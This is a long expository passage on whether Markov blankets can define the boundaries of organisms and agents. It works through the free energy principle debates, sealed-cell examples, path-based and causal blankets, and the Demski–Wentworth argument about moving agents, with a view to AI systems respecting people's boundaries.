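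Beck and Ramstead's later detection algorithm partly answers the circularity objection, because nobody has to specify the interior first. But someone still has to decide which parts to record and which of their properties to measure.

### Are there really two kinds of blanket?

In his commentary, *Maps and territories, smoke, and mirrors*, Friston answers "yes and no" to the question of whether Pearl and Friston blankets are different things. He regards both as ordinary Markov blankets. Pearl blankets belong to graphs without loops, and Friston blankets apply the same idea to systems that change over time. His example is the present, which forms a blanket between the past and the future. According to the response to the commentaries, Thomas Parr and Maxwell Ramstead also held that there is only one mathematical object, used in different settings.

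Bruineberg and colleagues answer with "a resounding no", and they draw on Friston's own work for support. In 2021, Friston, Da Costa and Parr wrote that the present is not a blanket of the kind their theory needs. That theory concerns blankets in a system's steady state, in which the probabilities of its states no longer change. It also requires sparse coupling, which rules out direct influence between the interior and the environment. A Friston blanket is therefore a conditional independence together with several substantial assumptions. This seems right, but it doesn't contradict Friston as much as they suggest, because he can call his blankets a kind of conditional independence and still require the extra assumptions.

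They disagree more fundamentally about interpretation. Friston writes that his theory uses blankets "to model the actual boundaries of living systems", and that this is the aim whether one is a realist or an instrumentalist about the model. Bruineberg and colleagues take this as an admission that he uses blankets for more than Pearl did.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, welcome the distinction but see a continuum of readings from instrumental to ontological rather than a sharp divide. A coastline might be an intermediate case. Its position on a map depends on the scale and tide the cartographer chooses, but the sea exists whether or not anyone maps it.

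Bruineberg and colleagues are sympathetic to the idea of a spectrum, but they reject putting Pearl blankets at one end and Friston blankets at the other. The kind of blanket does not determine the attitude one takes towards it. A statistician could use a Pearl blanket to find a real feature of the world, and an instrumentalist could treat a Friston blanket as a convenient fiction. For AI designers, this means that ordinary statistical tools may still find real boundaries, although they cannot show that a boundary they find is real.

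Mel Andrews doubts that anyone has made the mistake. In *Making reification concrete*, she compares modelling to a game in which children pretend that sand is lava, which is harmless as long as they remember that it is sand. On her reading, talk of cells "having" blankets is part of the game. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that this may describe some researchers but not all. For example, Ramstead and colleagues called their own claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems "ontological" in a 2019 paper. By the time of the commentaries, Bruineberg and colleagues counted Ramstead among the full-blown instrumentalists, but they placed Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, among the steadfast realists.

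Others thought the article was not critical enough. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022), by Raja and colleagues, accepts the distinction and argues that Friston blankets, even if they exist, fail to do what is expected of them.

### Why there may be no single boundary

Friston concedes that no blanket or scale is privileged, and that there are "many ways of carving nature at its joints". A cell has a blanket, and so do the organ and the person it belongs to. He denies that this makes the choice arbitrary, because at any given scale only some ways of dividing a system produce a blanket smaller than the rest of the system, and a modeller cannot change which ones do.

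That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks blankets are wholly invented, but it helps less if someone needs one particular boundary. A hospital ward may have thousands of equally good separations, around its cells, organs, patients, families and ventilation system, and an AI told to respect the patients would have to know which ones to use.

Philosophers have long faced this problem in a dispute about where the mind ends. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers described a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address there. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and so is part of his mind. Their opponents think the mind is confined to the head and Otto merely uses the notebook.

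A simple chain shows how little a blanket can do to settle this:

museum's address → guidebook → notebook → what Otto reads → what he believes → where he walks → where he arrives

If the interior is what Otto believes, its blanket consists of what he reads and where he walks, and the notebook is in the environment. This is roughly Hohwy's view, on which the mind lies within the brain's blanket and the brain must infer everything beyond it. If the interior also includes what Otto reads and the notebook, the blanket consists of the guidebook and where he walks. This separation is just as exact, because once we know what was in the guidebook, the museum's real address gives us no further information about what Otto wrote, read or believed. Both sides can therefore accept the same graph and probabilities and still disagree about which blanket bounds Otto's mind.

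Clark is content with this result. He holds that the boundaries blankets indicate are often "malleable (over time) and multiple (at a given time)", so Otto's mind might include the notebook only while he consults it. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein, who proposed blankets as a criterion for the mind's boundaries, likewise accept that blankets are nested and can reach into the environment. Their reply to Bruineberg and colleagues objected to a "literalist fallacy", the assumption that realists about these boundaries must believe the physical world literally contains Markov blankets. Bruineberg and colleagues answered that a more moderate realist still needs a stable mapping between the model and the system, and that the existing demonstrations use toy models in which someone has already fixed that mapping.

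In their commentary *Markov blankets do not demarcate the boundaries of the mind*, Richard Menary and Alexander Gillett deny that blankets can decide the matter. They had already argued in 2020 that reading boundaries off the formalism requires a strongly Platonist and Pythagorean attitude, on which reality is fundamentally mathematical. Facchin's objection supports them on different grounds. If "internal" just means "inside the blanket", and the blanket encloses whatever makes up the mind, then the mind is internal by definition, wherever it happens to be. That definition gives someone who doubts that Otto's notebook is part of his mind no reason to change their view.

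Knowledge of how the parts work could decide the question. In *Return of the math*, Lincoln Colling gives the example of two people who sit side by side and swing their legs in opposite directions, faster and faster. They tend to fall into step, just as two limbs of one person do. The same equations describe both cases, and some researchers concluded that the pair forms a single system. But pendulum clocks synchronise similarly, and the equations do not show which clocks will. Predicting that requires knowing that walls carry vibrations, so clocks on the same wall synchronise but clocks on opposite walls do not. Colling thinks that anyone who draws a blanket around a mind needs to give the same sort of explanation, based on facts about the mechanism rather than on the formalism itself.

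The philosopher Kathryn Nave looks for such facts in metabolism. Organisms constantly replace the matter they are made of, and she argued in her commentary that leaving this turnover out "fundamentally misconceive[s] what an organism is". A stone keeps its structure if nothing disturbs it, whereas a cell has to keep rebuilding its structure, including its membrane. Her book *A Drive to Survive* (2025) argues against the free energy principle as a theory of life. If she is right, a membrane is the edge of a living thing because the cell produces it and depends on it. A graph could contain the reactions that produce the membrane, but the blanket condition would not single them out.

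Clark's tolerance of shifting boundaries is reasonable in a theory of the mind, which has little need for a unique answer, but it is harder to accept in a safety rule. If an AI alters an entry in Otto's notebook, whether it has tampered with his memory or only edited a notebook depends on whether the notebook is inside his boundary. Measuring infiltration more precisely would not show which description the rule should use.

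### A machine with only its model to consult

An AI cannot compare its world model directly with the world. In *Markov blankets and Bayesian territories*, Jeff Beck, who later developed the detection algorithm with Ramstead, pointed out that people can't either. Everyone has only models and observations, so he thinks the complaint about confusing map and territory amounts to a true but irrelevant point. He thinks a blanket in the observations marks out an object because one can ignore what is inside it and still predict what happens outside. This is why physicists can usually treat a proton as a single thing without tracking its parts.

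Predictive success is good evidence that a boundary is useful for prediction. But an AI that wants to leave people alone needs boundaries for a different purpose, and the boundary that best compresses its observations may not serve that purpose. For example, a traffic model may predict a city's traffic very well by treating each car and its passengers as a single object, but it then has no variable for a child in the back seat, and so no boundary around her.

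The AI can act and see what changes, as well as predict. Victor Btesh, Neil Bramley and David Lagnado stress this in *Redressing the emperor in causal clothing*. They note that even rats distinguish a light or noise that signals food from one they have caused themselves. To do this, an animal must represent its own actions as coming from outside the system it is learning about, so its model needs a boundary around itself. To a second agent, however, the first agent's intervention is just another cause in the world, and Btesh and his colleagues conclude that where to draw the boundary depends on the modeller's goal.

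Intervening would help an AI with one of Facchin's two missing rules, since it can show whether an arrow in the model corresponds to a real influence. But when the system is a person, testing whether something can reach her interior without passing through her boundary would mean trying to get it in, which could harm her. The AI would need to learn most of what it knows about human boundaries from observation, harmless interventions and what people tell it.

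An AI could also be confidently wrong about where a person's boundary lies. Daniel Yon and Philip Corlett suggest in *Causal surgery under a Markov blanket* that people have "cognitive blankets", which represent what they can and cannot control. Some patients with psychosis believe that they control events they have no influence over, or that someone else is performing their actions. Yon and Corlett speculate that these patients may have a disordered blanket that persists because they seldom act in ways that would test it. An AI that rarely tested its model of a person's boundary might also keep its errors.

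Some errors would not show up in the AI's own measurements. The poisoned bacterium had an infiltration of 0.5 bits per step because poison that seeped through the membrane switched off the signal inside. Suppose an AI's world model has variables for the receptor and the signal but none for the poison. When the receptor is on, the AI sees the signal fail half the time and attributes this to noise inside the cell. Because its model has no variable for anything that leaks in, it calculates an infiltration of zero. Critch's definition avoids this error because each of his states describes the entire world, but no AI will have a model like that. Collecting more data on the same two variables would only make the AI more confident in its answer. To find the leak, it would have to suspect that the noise has a cause and add a variable for it, or hear about the poison from someone whose model includes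 it.

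## Does a physical boundary guarantee statistical separation?

An AI's world model could have every variable and causal arrow right and still contain no Markov blanket for a perfectly sealed cell. No direct influence crosses the membrane, but the nutrient outside and the signal inside may remain informative about each other even when the membrane's exact present state is known.

For several years, much of the literature on the free energy principle treated the seal and the blanket as the same thing.

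### Why a seal seemed to be enough

Friston's equations of motion allow the same influences as Critch's definition, and neither lets the interior and environment influence each other directly. Pearl's graph rule seems to make the boundary a Markov blanket, since this sparse coupling places every parent, child and co-parent of the interior in the boundary.

But a cell and its surroundings form a loop, so the rule applies only if each variable has a separate copy at each moment. The blanket it returns then includes copies from other moments. In the traditional version of Friston's theory, the test is instead whether the interior and environment of a system in its steady state are independent given the boundary at a single instant. However, the signal in a cell now and the nutrient around it now both depend on how much nutrient there was a minute ago. That earlier nutrient affected the signal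 through the receptor's state at the time, which the test leaves out.

### Where a seal is enough

Sparse coupling does yield a blanket in many systems at thermodynamic equilibrium. At equilibrium every change happens as often as its reverse, so a film of the system would look equally natural run backwards. The probability of a state then depends only on its energy E:

P(state) = exp(−βE) / Z

Here β is larger the colder the system is, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the parts interact in pairs and no pair joins the interior to the environment, the energy splits in two:

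E = E_int(interior, boundary) + E_ext(boundary, environment)

The exponential of a sum is a product. As Aguilera and colleagues point out, fixing the boundary therefore leaves one factor that depends only on the interior and another that depends only on the environment:

P(interior, environment | boundary) ∝ exp(−βE_int) × exp(−βE_ext)

That is the blanket condition, and it holds however strong the interactions are.

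Living things are not at equilibrium. They take in food and give off heat, and these processes don't normally run in reverse. Such a system can still have a steady state, but the logarithm of its probabilities no longer has to split into separate terms along the same lines as the influences between its parts.

### A sealed cell without a blanket

Three variables are enough to show this. Let x be the nutrient level outside a cell, b the activity of a receptor on its surface, and y the strength of a signal inside, each measured as a deviation from its average. Over a short time dt they change by

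dx = −x dt + noise

db = (kx − b) dt + noise

dy = (kb − y) dt + noise

Left alone, each variable would lose 63% of any deviation from zero in one unit of time. The nutrient acts on the receptor with strength k, and the receptor acts on the signal with the same strength. The three noises are independent, each with variance 2 per unit time. The nutrient never acts on the signal directly, and nothing inside the cell acts on the nutrient.

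In the steady state the variances and covariances have stopped changing, which is enough to determine them. The covariance of x and b, for example, gains k times the variance of x per unit time and loses twice its own value. Since the variance of x is 1, the two rates balance at k/2. The same reasoning gives the rest:

var(b) = 1 + k²/2

cov(x, y) = k²/4

cov(b, y) = k/2 + 3k³/8

var(y) = 1 + k²/2 + 3k⁴/8

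The steady state is Gaussian, so the covariance that remains between x and y once b is known is

cov(x, y | b) = cov(x, y) − cov(x, b) cov(b, y) / var(b) = −(k⁴/16) / (1 + k²/2)

This is zero only if k is zero. The partial correlation, which is the correlation between x and y at a fixed value of b, is about −0.04 at k = 1 and about −0.36 at k = 3. At k = 3, the mutual information between x and y is about 0.11 bits when b is unknown and about 0.10 bits given b, so conditioning on the receptor removes very little of the dependence. It mostly changes the sign of the correlation, from +0.38 to −0.36.

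The sign is negative because the signal follows the receptor with a delay. Suppose the receptor is at its average level and the signal is high. The receptor was probably high a little earlier and has since fallen, which suggests that there is not much nutrient around. The signal inside the cell therefore carries information about the receptor's past that the receptor's present value does not reveal.

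Now make the influences symmetric, so that each variable pushes back on whatever pushes it:

dx = (cb − x) dt + noise

db = (cx + cy − b) dt + noise

dy = (cb − y) dt + noise

This system is at equilibrium for any c between 0 and about 0.71; above that, its variables grow without bound. Its energy is ½(x² + b² + y²) − cb(x + y), which has no term multiplying x by y. For Gaussian variables, conditional independence corresponds to zeros in the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) shows that a blanket is equivalent to zeros in the entries that link interior to environment. With symmetric coupling and equal noises, the precision matrix is proportional to the matrix of influences. Since x and y don't influence each other directly, the entry linking them is zero, and so is their partial correlation given b.

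A snapshot can err in the other direction too. Return to the one-way chain with k = 1, and let some nutrient seep through the membrane and push the signal directly with strength h, so that

dy = (kb + hx − y) dt + noise

The direct push adds a positive correlation, which cancels the negative one exactly when h = k⁴/8. With k = 1 and h = 1/8, x and y are independent given b. An AI that identified boundaries from snapshots would conclude that the leaking cell had a perfect boundary and the sealed cell did not.

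### How general the failure is

Friston's 2013 paper defined a blanket by which influences are missing (sparse coupling), whereas later papers defined it by the independence of interior and environment, given the boundary, in the steady state. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) noted that nobody had worked out how the two definitions were related, and proved that neither implies the other. Its first example has one variable each for the environment, the passive boundary, the active boundary and the interior, and includes every influence that sparse coupling allows, all at the same strength. The partial correlation between environment and interior, given the boundary, is about 0.15, so the two are not independent. The second example adds weak influences that sparse coupling forbids, including direct ones between interior and environment.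 With the strength of these influences tuned to about −0.08, interior and environment are exactly independent given the boundary.

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) tested whether examples like these are rare by studying linear systems whose parts influence one another only weakly. They expanded the precision matrix in powers of the coupling strength. To first order, sparse coupling gives a blanket, but the second-order terms generally break it. Those terms come from any boundary variable that directly influences both the interior and the environment. Both sides respond to that variable's recent values, so they stay correlated even when its present value is known.

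These terms can cancel, but only for particular combinations of strengths. A few arrangements don't produce them at all, such as a loop in which influence runs in only one direction. The chain from nutrient to signal doesn't produce them either, so its conditional covariance starts at k⁴ and is very small when k is 1. Symmetric coupling is the only arrangement they found that preserves statistical separation as the influences grow stronger. They expect nonlinear systems to do worse than linear ones, since nonlinearity adds further dependencies between the variables.

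Approximate blankets are still possible. If every influence is a tenth as strong as the pull back to average, the second-order terms are at most a few thousandths per boundary variable, and few observers would notice them. But an animal that depends on its senses is probably coupled to its surroundings more strongly than that.

### Tests on chaotic and magnetic models

In 2022 Aguilera and a partly different team ran two numerical tests on nonlinear systems, reported in the paper on knitting blankets. The first used two Lorenz systems, each a set of three equations known for chaotic behaviour, which interact through one variable on each side. Friston and others had reported a blanket in this system after approximating its steady state with a Gaussian, which keeps only averages and covariances and discards any other form of dependence. Aguilera and colleagues instead estimated the probabilities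 directly from 10 million trajectories with random starting points, dividing the range of each of the six variables into 25 bins.

The conditional mutual information between the two interiors was clearly above zero. Sparse data can make independent variables look dependent, and six variables with 25 bins each make about 244 million cells, many more than there were trajectories. But when the team ran the same procedure on two uncoupled Lorenz systems, the measure stayed close to zero. They also note that Friston and his co-authors had claimed a blanket only for the Gaussian approximation.

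Their second test used the Ising model, in which each of several spins points up or down and tends to align with, or against, the spins that influence it. With six spins, they could calculate the probabilities exactly. They drew random influence strengths for 10,000 configurations, always leaving out any influence between interior and environment. When the influences were symmetric, the system was at equilibrium and the conditional mutual information was exactly zero. With asymmetric influences, it was nonzero and tended to rise with entropy production, a measure of how easily one could tell a film of the system from the same film in reverse. It was especially noticeable near the transition between ordered and disordered behaviour.

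A snapshot therefore tends to be more misleading the further the system is from equilibrium, at least in these small models. This is a problem for using snapshots to find organisms, which are among the systems furthest from equilibrium. However, the models have only six spins, a limitation that defenders of Markov blankets have emphasized.

### Conditions that restore the blanket

In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied that Biehl and his co-authors had made interesting observations, some of them correct, but none that undermined the theory. They granted that sparse coupling does not generally imply a blanket. They said the theory applies only to systems that have both, and that the task is to identify those systems.

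Their answer divides a system's motion in a steady state into two parts. One pushes the system towards more probable states, counteracting the scattering effect of noise. The other, called solenoidal flow, circulates the system among equally probable states and is absent at equilibrium. Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) had argued that the missing influences rule out circulation between the two sides, and so induce a blanket. The reply instead adds the condition that no solenoidal coupling links the interior and active boundary, taken together, to the environment and passive boundary. Circulation within each side is allowed, and Friston and colleagues give the examples of the eardrum vibrating with the air outside it and pacemakers in the brain driving breathing.

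This condition works, but it excludes many systems, including the nutrient chain. Biehl and his co-authors had already studied a similar but stricter condition, which also forbids circulation between the environment and the passive boundary, and between the interior and the active boundary. The passive boundary can then no longer influence the interior directly. The four parts interact in a row, from environment to passive boundary to active boundary to interior, and Biehl and colleagues doubt that one can still speak of sensing and acting. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues found the same problem in weakly coupled linear systems even under the looser condition, at least to first order. In such a system, the retina could affect the brain only through the muscles that move the eye. Friston and his co-authors suggest that such rows may be common where influences have a short range, with a cell's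 membrane as the passive boundary and the protein filaments beneath it as the active one.

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, accept the criticism and work out when it applies. Their result covers linear systems and, with extra terms, nonlinear ones whose steady state is Gaussian. In the linear case, if an environmental variable and an interior variable don't directly influence each other, they are conditionally independent exactly when a sum over all the other variables is zero. Each term in the sum is one of those other variables' solenoidal coupling to the environmental variable, multiplied by its precision-matrix entry with the interior variable.

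The total can be zero because positive and negative products cancel, as in the leaking cell, or because every product is zero. Heins and Da Costa think the second is what happens in large systems. If each variable is linked to only a few others, the two lists will seldom overlap. Suppose one variable has five solenoidal couplings and the other has five links in the precision matrix. If both sets are chosen at random from 20 variables, they have no variable in common about 19% of the time. With 1,000 variables, this rises to about 98%. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023), in *On Bayesian Mechanics*, also hold that blankets are rare in small systems but become almost certain as the number of dimensions grows. Heins and Da Costa also discuss a stronger "sparse coupling conjecture", that two variables are conditionally independent whenever at least one of them has no direct influence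 on the other. They verify it for systems that meet the condition on circulation, but the nutrient chain shows that it can fail in other systems.

The argument from size relies on the weak assumption that links fall at random. A variable in a thin membrane is next to both the interior and the environment, so it is far more likely than most to appear on both lists. Heins and Da Costa acknowledge that whether blankets are rare depends on which systems one expects to meet. Aguilera and his co-authors called the appeal to high dimension speculation.

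### Two million variables and a thick skin

*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) tests this by simulating two chemicals that react and diffuse across a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 points, giving about two million variables. One chemical, the activator, produces more of itself by consuming the other. It gathers into spots that grow, divide, compete for the other chemical and die. Everything spreads by diffusion between neighbouring points, so if short-range influences and a great many variables were enough to produce Markov blankets, the spots should have them.

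For each of 96,315 observations of a spot, Pearson compared the average amount of activator in its core with the average in a surrounding ring about as wide as the spot's radius. Without conditioning on anything, core and ring shared 0.075 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). He then tried several boundaries:

- When he conditioned on the flow of both chemicals across the spot's edge, the dependence rose to 0.130 nats.
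- When he conditioned on their concentrations at the edge, it fell to 0.061 nats.
- When he conditioned on the flow and on a band of the surrounding field about one radius thick, and compared the core with a ring beyond the band, it fell almost to zero. With the flow alone, this version of the test had given 0.173 nats.

The rise is another case of explaining away. The diffusive flow depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides, so it is a common effect of both.

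Pearson summarised each region by a few averages, and a complete description of the edge might have screened off the inside from the outside better than two numbers did. His equations also contain no noise, unlike Friston's. For these reasons, the failure of the thin boundary is not conclusive. The success of the thick boundary is harder to use as a way of identifying spots, because he repeated the test on disks of the same size where there was no spot, and they had blankets too, with a thinner band. Almost any patch of a diffusing medium becomes independent of distant patches once you condition on enough of what lies between. The spots differ only in needing a somewhat thicker band, so an AI that searched such a medium for thick blankets would find them everywhere, whether or not a spot was there.

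### Following the boundary through time

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Causal blankets*, give a reason not to look for an agent's boundary in a snapshot. If a blanket holds at a single instant, the interior cannot share more information with the environment than it shares with the boundary at that instant. Memory breaks this rule. A woman who remembers her childhood home carries information about a building that is still standing, even if nothing on her retinas or in her hands reflects it now. Her memory and the house are therefore dependent given her present boundary. A snapshot test would count this dependence as a leak, and the leak would appear larger the more she remembered.

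Several later papers therefore define blankets over paths, meaning the whole course of each variable over a period. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) requires the boundary's path to make the interior's path independent of the environment's. In the nutrient chain this restores the separation completely. The nutrient's path comes from its own noise, the receptor's path from the nutrient's path and the receptor's noise, and the signal's path from the receptor's path and the signal's noise. The joint probability is therefore

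P(path of x) × P(path of b | path of x) × P(path of y | path of b)

When the path of b is fixed, no factor contains both x and y, so x and y are independent for every value of k. Someone who has watched the receptor throughout already knows what it was doing earlier, so they learn nothing more from the signal. Likewise, the woman's path includes the years when she saw the house.

Beck and Ramstead accept that sealed systems do not generally have blankets in their steady states, and build their detection algorithm on paths instead. But they claim path independence even when the boundary responds to both sides at once, and that is too general. In the symmetric system, b moves at a rate that depends on x + y. Someone who knows its whole path knows roughly what x + y was at each moment, so a high x suggests a low y. The two definitions disagree about both examples:

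| System | Correlation of x and y given b now | Given the whole path of b |
|---|---|---|
| One-way chain, k = 3 | −0.36 | 0 |
| Symmetric coupling, c = 0.5 | 0 | −0.10 |

The problem disappears if the boundary has separate passive and active parts, the interior does not directly influence the passive part, the environment does not directly influence the active part, and the noises are independent. Under these conditions, sparse coupling in Friston's and Critch's sense guarantees a blanket over paths, whether or not the system is at equilibrium. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) divides a single-celled organism this way, with the cell's surface as the passive part and the filaments beneath it as the active part.

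The guarantee only helps an observer who has the path. In the chain with k = 3, adding a reading of the receptor from one time unit before the snapshot weakens the partial correlation from −0.36 to about −0.14. More frequent readings would weaken it further. An observer who sees each cell only once gets no benefit, and could not tell the sealed cell from one with a leak. Long records are also difficult to use, because each extra reading is another variable to condition on, and estimates of conditional mutual information quickly get worse as variables are added.

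Critch's measures require less data. Infiltration is conditioned on the present state of both the interior and the boundary, so an old memory does not count as a leak. Each observation requires only two complete readings, but they must be close together in time. In the same chain, infiltration is about 0.003 bits when the readings are a tenth of a time unit apart and about 0.22 bits when they are a whole unit apart. A slow observer would therefore report a leak where there is none, as with the shout that startles someone within one long time step.

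### Causal blankets

Rosas and his co-authors take a different approach, which needs neither a steady state nor a list of boundary variables. They start with two interacting processes, such as an organism and its surroundings, each recorded at regular intervals, and ask what in the history of one makes a difference to what the other does next.

To find out how the surroundings affect the organism, we group the surroundings' possible histories. Two histories belong to the same group if they give the same prediction for the organism's next state, whatever the organism's own history. The sensory variable is the group containing the actual history. It records everything about the surroundings' past that matters for what the organism does next, and nothing else. Swapping the roles of the organism and surroundings gives the active variable. Together, the two variables form a causal blanket. Rosas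 and colleagues prove that every such pair of processes has exactly one causal blanket, apart from differences in labelling.

A causal blanket does not guarantee complete statistical separation. It captures every influence from one side's past on the other side's next state, but the two next states may also be correlated in a way that neither history explains. This can happen when sampling is so slow that the sides interact between readings, or when the system's parts work together so closely that they cannot be predicted separately. The conditional mutual information between the two next states, given both histories, measures how much the blanket misses. If it is zero, the blanket separates the two sides' paths completely. If some variables are hidden, a causal blanket still summarises what is useful for prediction, but does not show what an intervention would do.

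The method also takes the division into two processes as given. In the nutrient chain, suppose that time moves in steps and each variable depends only on its direct causes one step earlier. If the signal is on one side and the nutrient and receptor are on the other, the sensory variable is the receptor's present state. If the receptor is grouped with the signal instead, the sensory variable is the nutrient level. The active variable is empty in both cases, since nothing in the cell affects the nutrient. Grouping the nutrient with the signal and leaving the receptor on its own also gives a causal blanket. Rosas and his co-authors suggest preferring divisions whose blankets miss little, but all three blankets miss nothing in this example, so the criterion doesn't favor any of these divisions.

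## Can a blanket follow an agent that moves?

The receptor and the signal in the last section stay in the same places, so a modeller can make one fixed list of the variables that belong to the cell. But if a world model has one variable for each place at each moment, the variables that describe a walking woman's body change with every step, and which ones come next depends on what she sees and hears.

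In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that an agent's movement defeats any attempt to draw its boundary with a Markov blanket. He credited the argument to another researcher, Sam Eisenstat. Demski later withdrew it, after a reply distinguished between a blanket that is a fixed set of variables and one that is computed from the variables.

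### A grasshopper and a light

*Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* reconstructs a conversation in which Demski used a grasshopper as his example. Suppose the grasshopper sits in the middle of three cells. A light comes on at the left or right end, with equal chance, and the grasshopper hops one cell towards it. The model has one variable for each cell before the hop and one for each cell after it, each recording whether the cell contains grasshopper or air.

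Before the hop, the interior is the middle cell. After it, these are the choices:

| Cells in the interior after the hop | Light on the left | Light on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | The grasshopper | Air |
| Right | Air | The grasshopper |
| Left and right | The grasshopper and a cell of air | The grasshopper and a cell of air |
| Neither | Misses the grasshopper | Misses the grasshopper |

Adding the middle cell to any of these adds only air. No fixed set of cells contains the whole grasshopper and nothing else in both histories.

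Further hops make the problem worse. On a large grid, a grasshopper that can hop in four directions may be in any of 121 cells after ten hops. A set certain to contain it must include all 121 cells, 120 of which hold only air. An AI that drew a person's boundary this way would have to stay out of every place she might have gone.

The argument applies to things whose path depends on what happens around them, and Demski points out that this includes almost everything we might want to call an agent. It doesn't apply to a stone that rolls down a track at a known speed, because the modeller can list in advance which cells the stone will occupy and when.

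Demski considers it a mathematical error to wait and see which way the grasshopper hops and then draw the blanket. Whether a set of variables is a blanket depends on the probabilities of all the histories the model allows, not on which one happens. Once the value of every variable is known, there is nothing left to learn, so every set is trivially a blanket.

The modeller could instead include a variable for the grasshopper at each moment, wherever it is, and a blanket could then follow it. But someone would have to find the grasshopper before building that model, and the blanket was supposed to be the way to find it.

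### Boundaries made of functions

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that Demski had defined blankets too narrowly. He used the term "structural blanket" for a fixed set of nodes that cuts a causal graph in two. But conditional independence is defined for any random variables, including ones computed from others, so a blanket can also consist of functions of the model's variables. In the discussion that followed, Demski gave skin temperature as an example. The rule for computing it, which is to find the skin and read the temperature there, stays the same even though the skin's location differs between histories.

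A few more details about the grasshopper show what this gains. Suppose that each end cell is warm or cool with equal chance, independently of the other cell and of where the grasshopper lands. A nerve inside the grasshopper registers the temperature of its skin correctly nine times in ten. How much the rest of the scene reveals about the nerve depends on what an observer already knows:

- If she knows the temperature of the left cell, the rest of the scene gives her about 0.41 bits about the nerve.
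- If she knows the temperatures of both cells, the grasshopper's position gives her about 0.27 bits.
- If she knows the temperature of the grasshopper's skin, nothing else in the scene tells her anything about the nerve.

The skin temperature is a blanket with only two possible values. A blanket made from the original variables would need both cells' temperatures and the grasshopper's position to give the same separation, which is the whole scene.

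Demski aimed his post mainly at Critch, but Critch's definition already allows for agents that move, because it doesn't tie the interior, boundary and environment to fixed places.

Demski at first marked the post "no longer endorsed" and referred readers to Wentworth's comment. He later replaced this with a more specific note, explaining that he had unnecessarily assumed the blankets would have to relate neatly to a causal model. The grasshopper argument is therefore still sound for structural blankets, but it doesn't rule out the other kind.

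Someone still has to choose the functions, and there are many candidates. Ten variables with two values each have 1,024 subsets, but the number of yes-or-no functions of those variables has 309 digits. Requiring independence does little to narrow the choice, because some function always provides it. For any interior and environment, one can group the environment's states by what they predict about the interior, as Rosas and his co-authors grouped histories, and the group is then a blanket. A blanket made of functions therefore exists for a grasshopper, half a grasshopper, or a grasshopper and the leaf next to it.

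Wentworth expected this objection. He wrote that someone who knows which functions form an agent's blanket presumably already knows where the agent will be. He still thought that agents' boundaries are basically Markov blankets, but that the simplest account leaves out something about where the agent is. Demski disagreed, since one can know that skin temperature and the light on the skin together form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. That is true, but whoever wrote the rule for computing skin temperature had to say how to recognise skin, and an AI that starts with cells and their contents has no such rule.

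The functions may also lose their causal meaning. Suppose the left cell is warm, the right cell is cool, and the grasshopper is on the right. An experimenter can set its skin temperature to "warm" by heating the right cell or by carrying the grasshopper to the left one. If a bird is watching the left cell, the grasshopper is safe if the cell is heated but in danger if it is carried, although both interventions set the same variable to the same value. Pearl's do(X = x) has a definite result because each variable has its own mechanism, and skin temperature has none in the model of cells. Skin temperature has a clear causal meaning only if every way of setting it has the same effect on whatever else matters.

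Demski reported that Eisenstat was "somewhat satisfied" by Wentworth's reply but saw further questions. Demski guessed that the causal properties would be the hardest to recover. Critch needs them to say what counts as an input or output of the agent. An AI that plans needs them too, because it has to predict how its own interventions would affect the boundary. In the reconstructed conversation, Demski said he saw no existing framework that would work, but also no fundamental reason why there couldn't be one.

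### Patterns that exist in only some histories

Martin Biehl, who later co-wrote the technical critique of the free energy principle, had raised the same problem seven years before Demski. Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2016), in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, imagined a computer model of the entire biosphere and asked how to pick out the living things in it. They listed three difficulties:

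- **Metabolism.** If the model tracks particles, someone who follows the particles in a bacterium will soon be following particles scattered around it.
- **Movement.** If the model tracks what happens at each place, the bacterium swims out of the places it started in.
- **Other histories.** If the continents had been in slightly different positions, the variables that make up a bacterium in our history might not have belonged to anything alive.

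They argued that the third difficulty rules out every method that assigns the same variables to the agent in every history. They thought Friston's 2013 method could handle metabolism and alternative histories in a model made of particles, because it redraws the arrows as the particles move, but they could not see how to apply it to a model made of places.

Their alternative is to look for patterns. A pattern is a set of variables together with particular values for them, so it may occur in one history and be absent from another. To measure how well a pattern holds together, they divide it into parts and calculate

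log [ P(whole pattern) / product of P(each part) ]

A pattern is integrated if this is positive for every way of dividing it into parts, which means the whole occurs more often than it would if the parts occurred independently.

Suppose the grasshopper stays where it lands for one more step. The pattern "grasshopper in the left cell at both steps" has probability 1/2, and so does each of its two parts. The ratio is 2, so the pattern scores one bit. It occurs when the light is on the left, and its mirror image occurs when the light is on the right, so together the patterns follow the grasshopper, which no fixed set of cells could do. But "air in the right cell at both steps" has the same probabilities and also scores one bit, so in this small world the score doesn't distinguish the grasshopper from a patch of air.

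Biehl and his co-authors ran their own tests on the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Their grid had 16 cells, with opposite edges joined. They calculated the score only for the division into single cells, so a positive score was necessary for integration but did not prove it. Over three time steps, a blank grid scored 4.9 and the highest-scoring grid scored 85.4. They also searched a history containing a moving shape for the highest-scoring pattern of 14 cells per step. That pattern used different cells at different steps and scored 54.4. When they started the shape one cell lower, the same pattern scored only 39.8, but it scored 54.4 again when they shifted it down by one cell.

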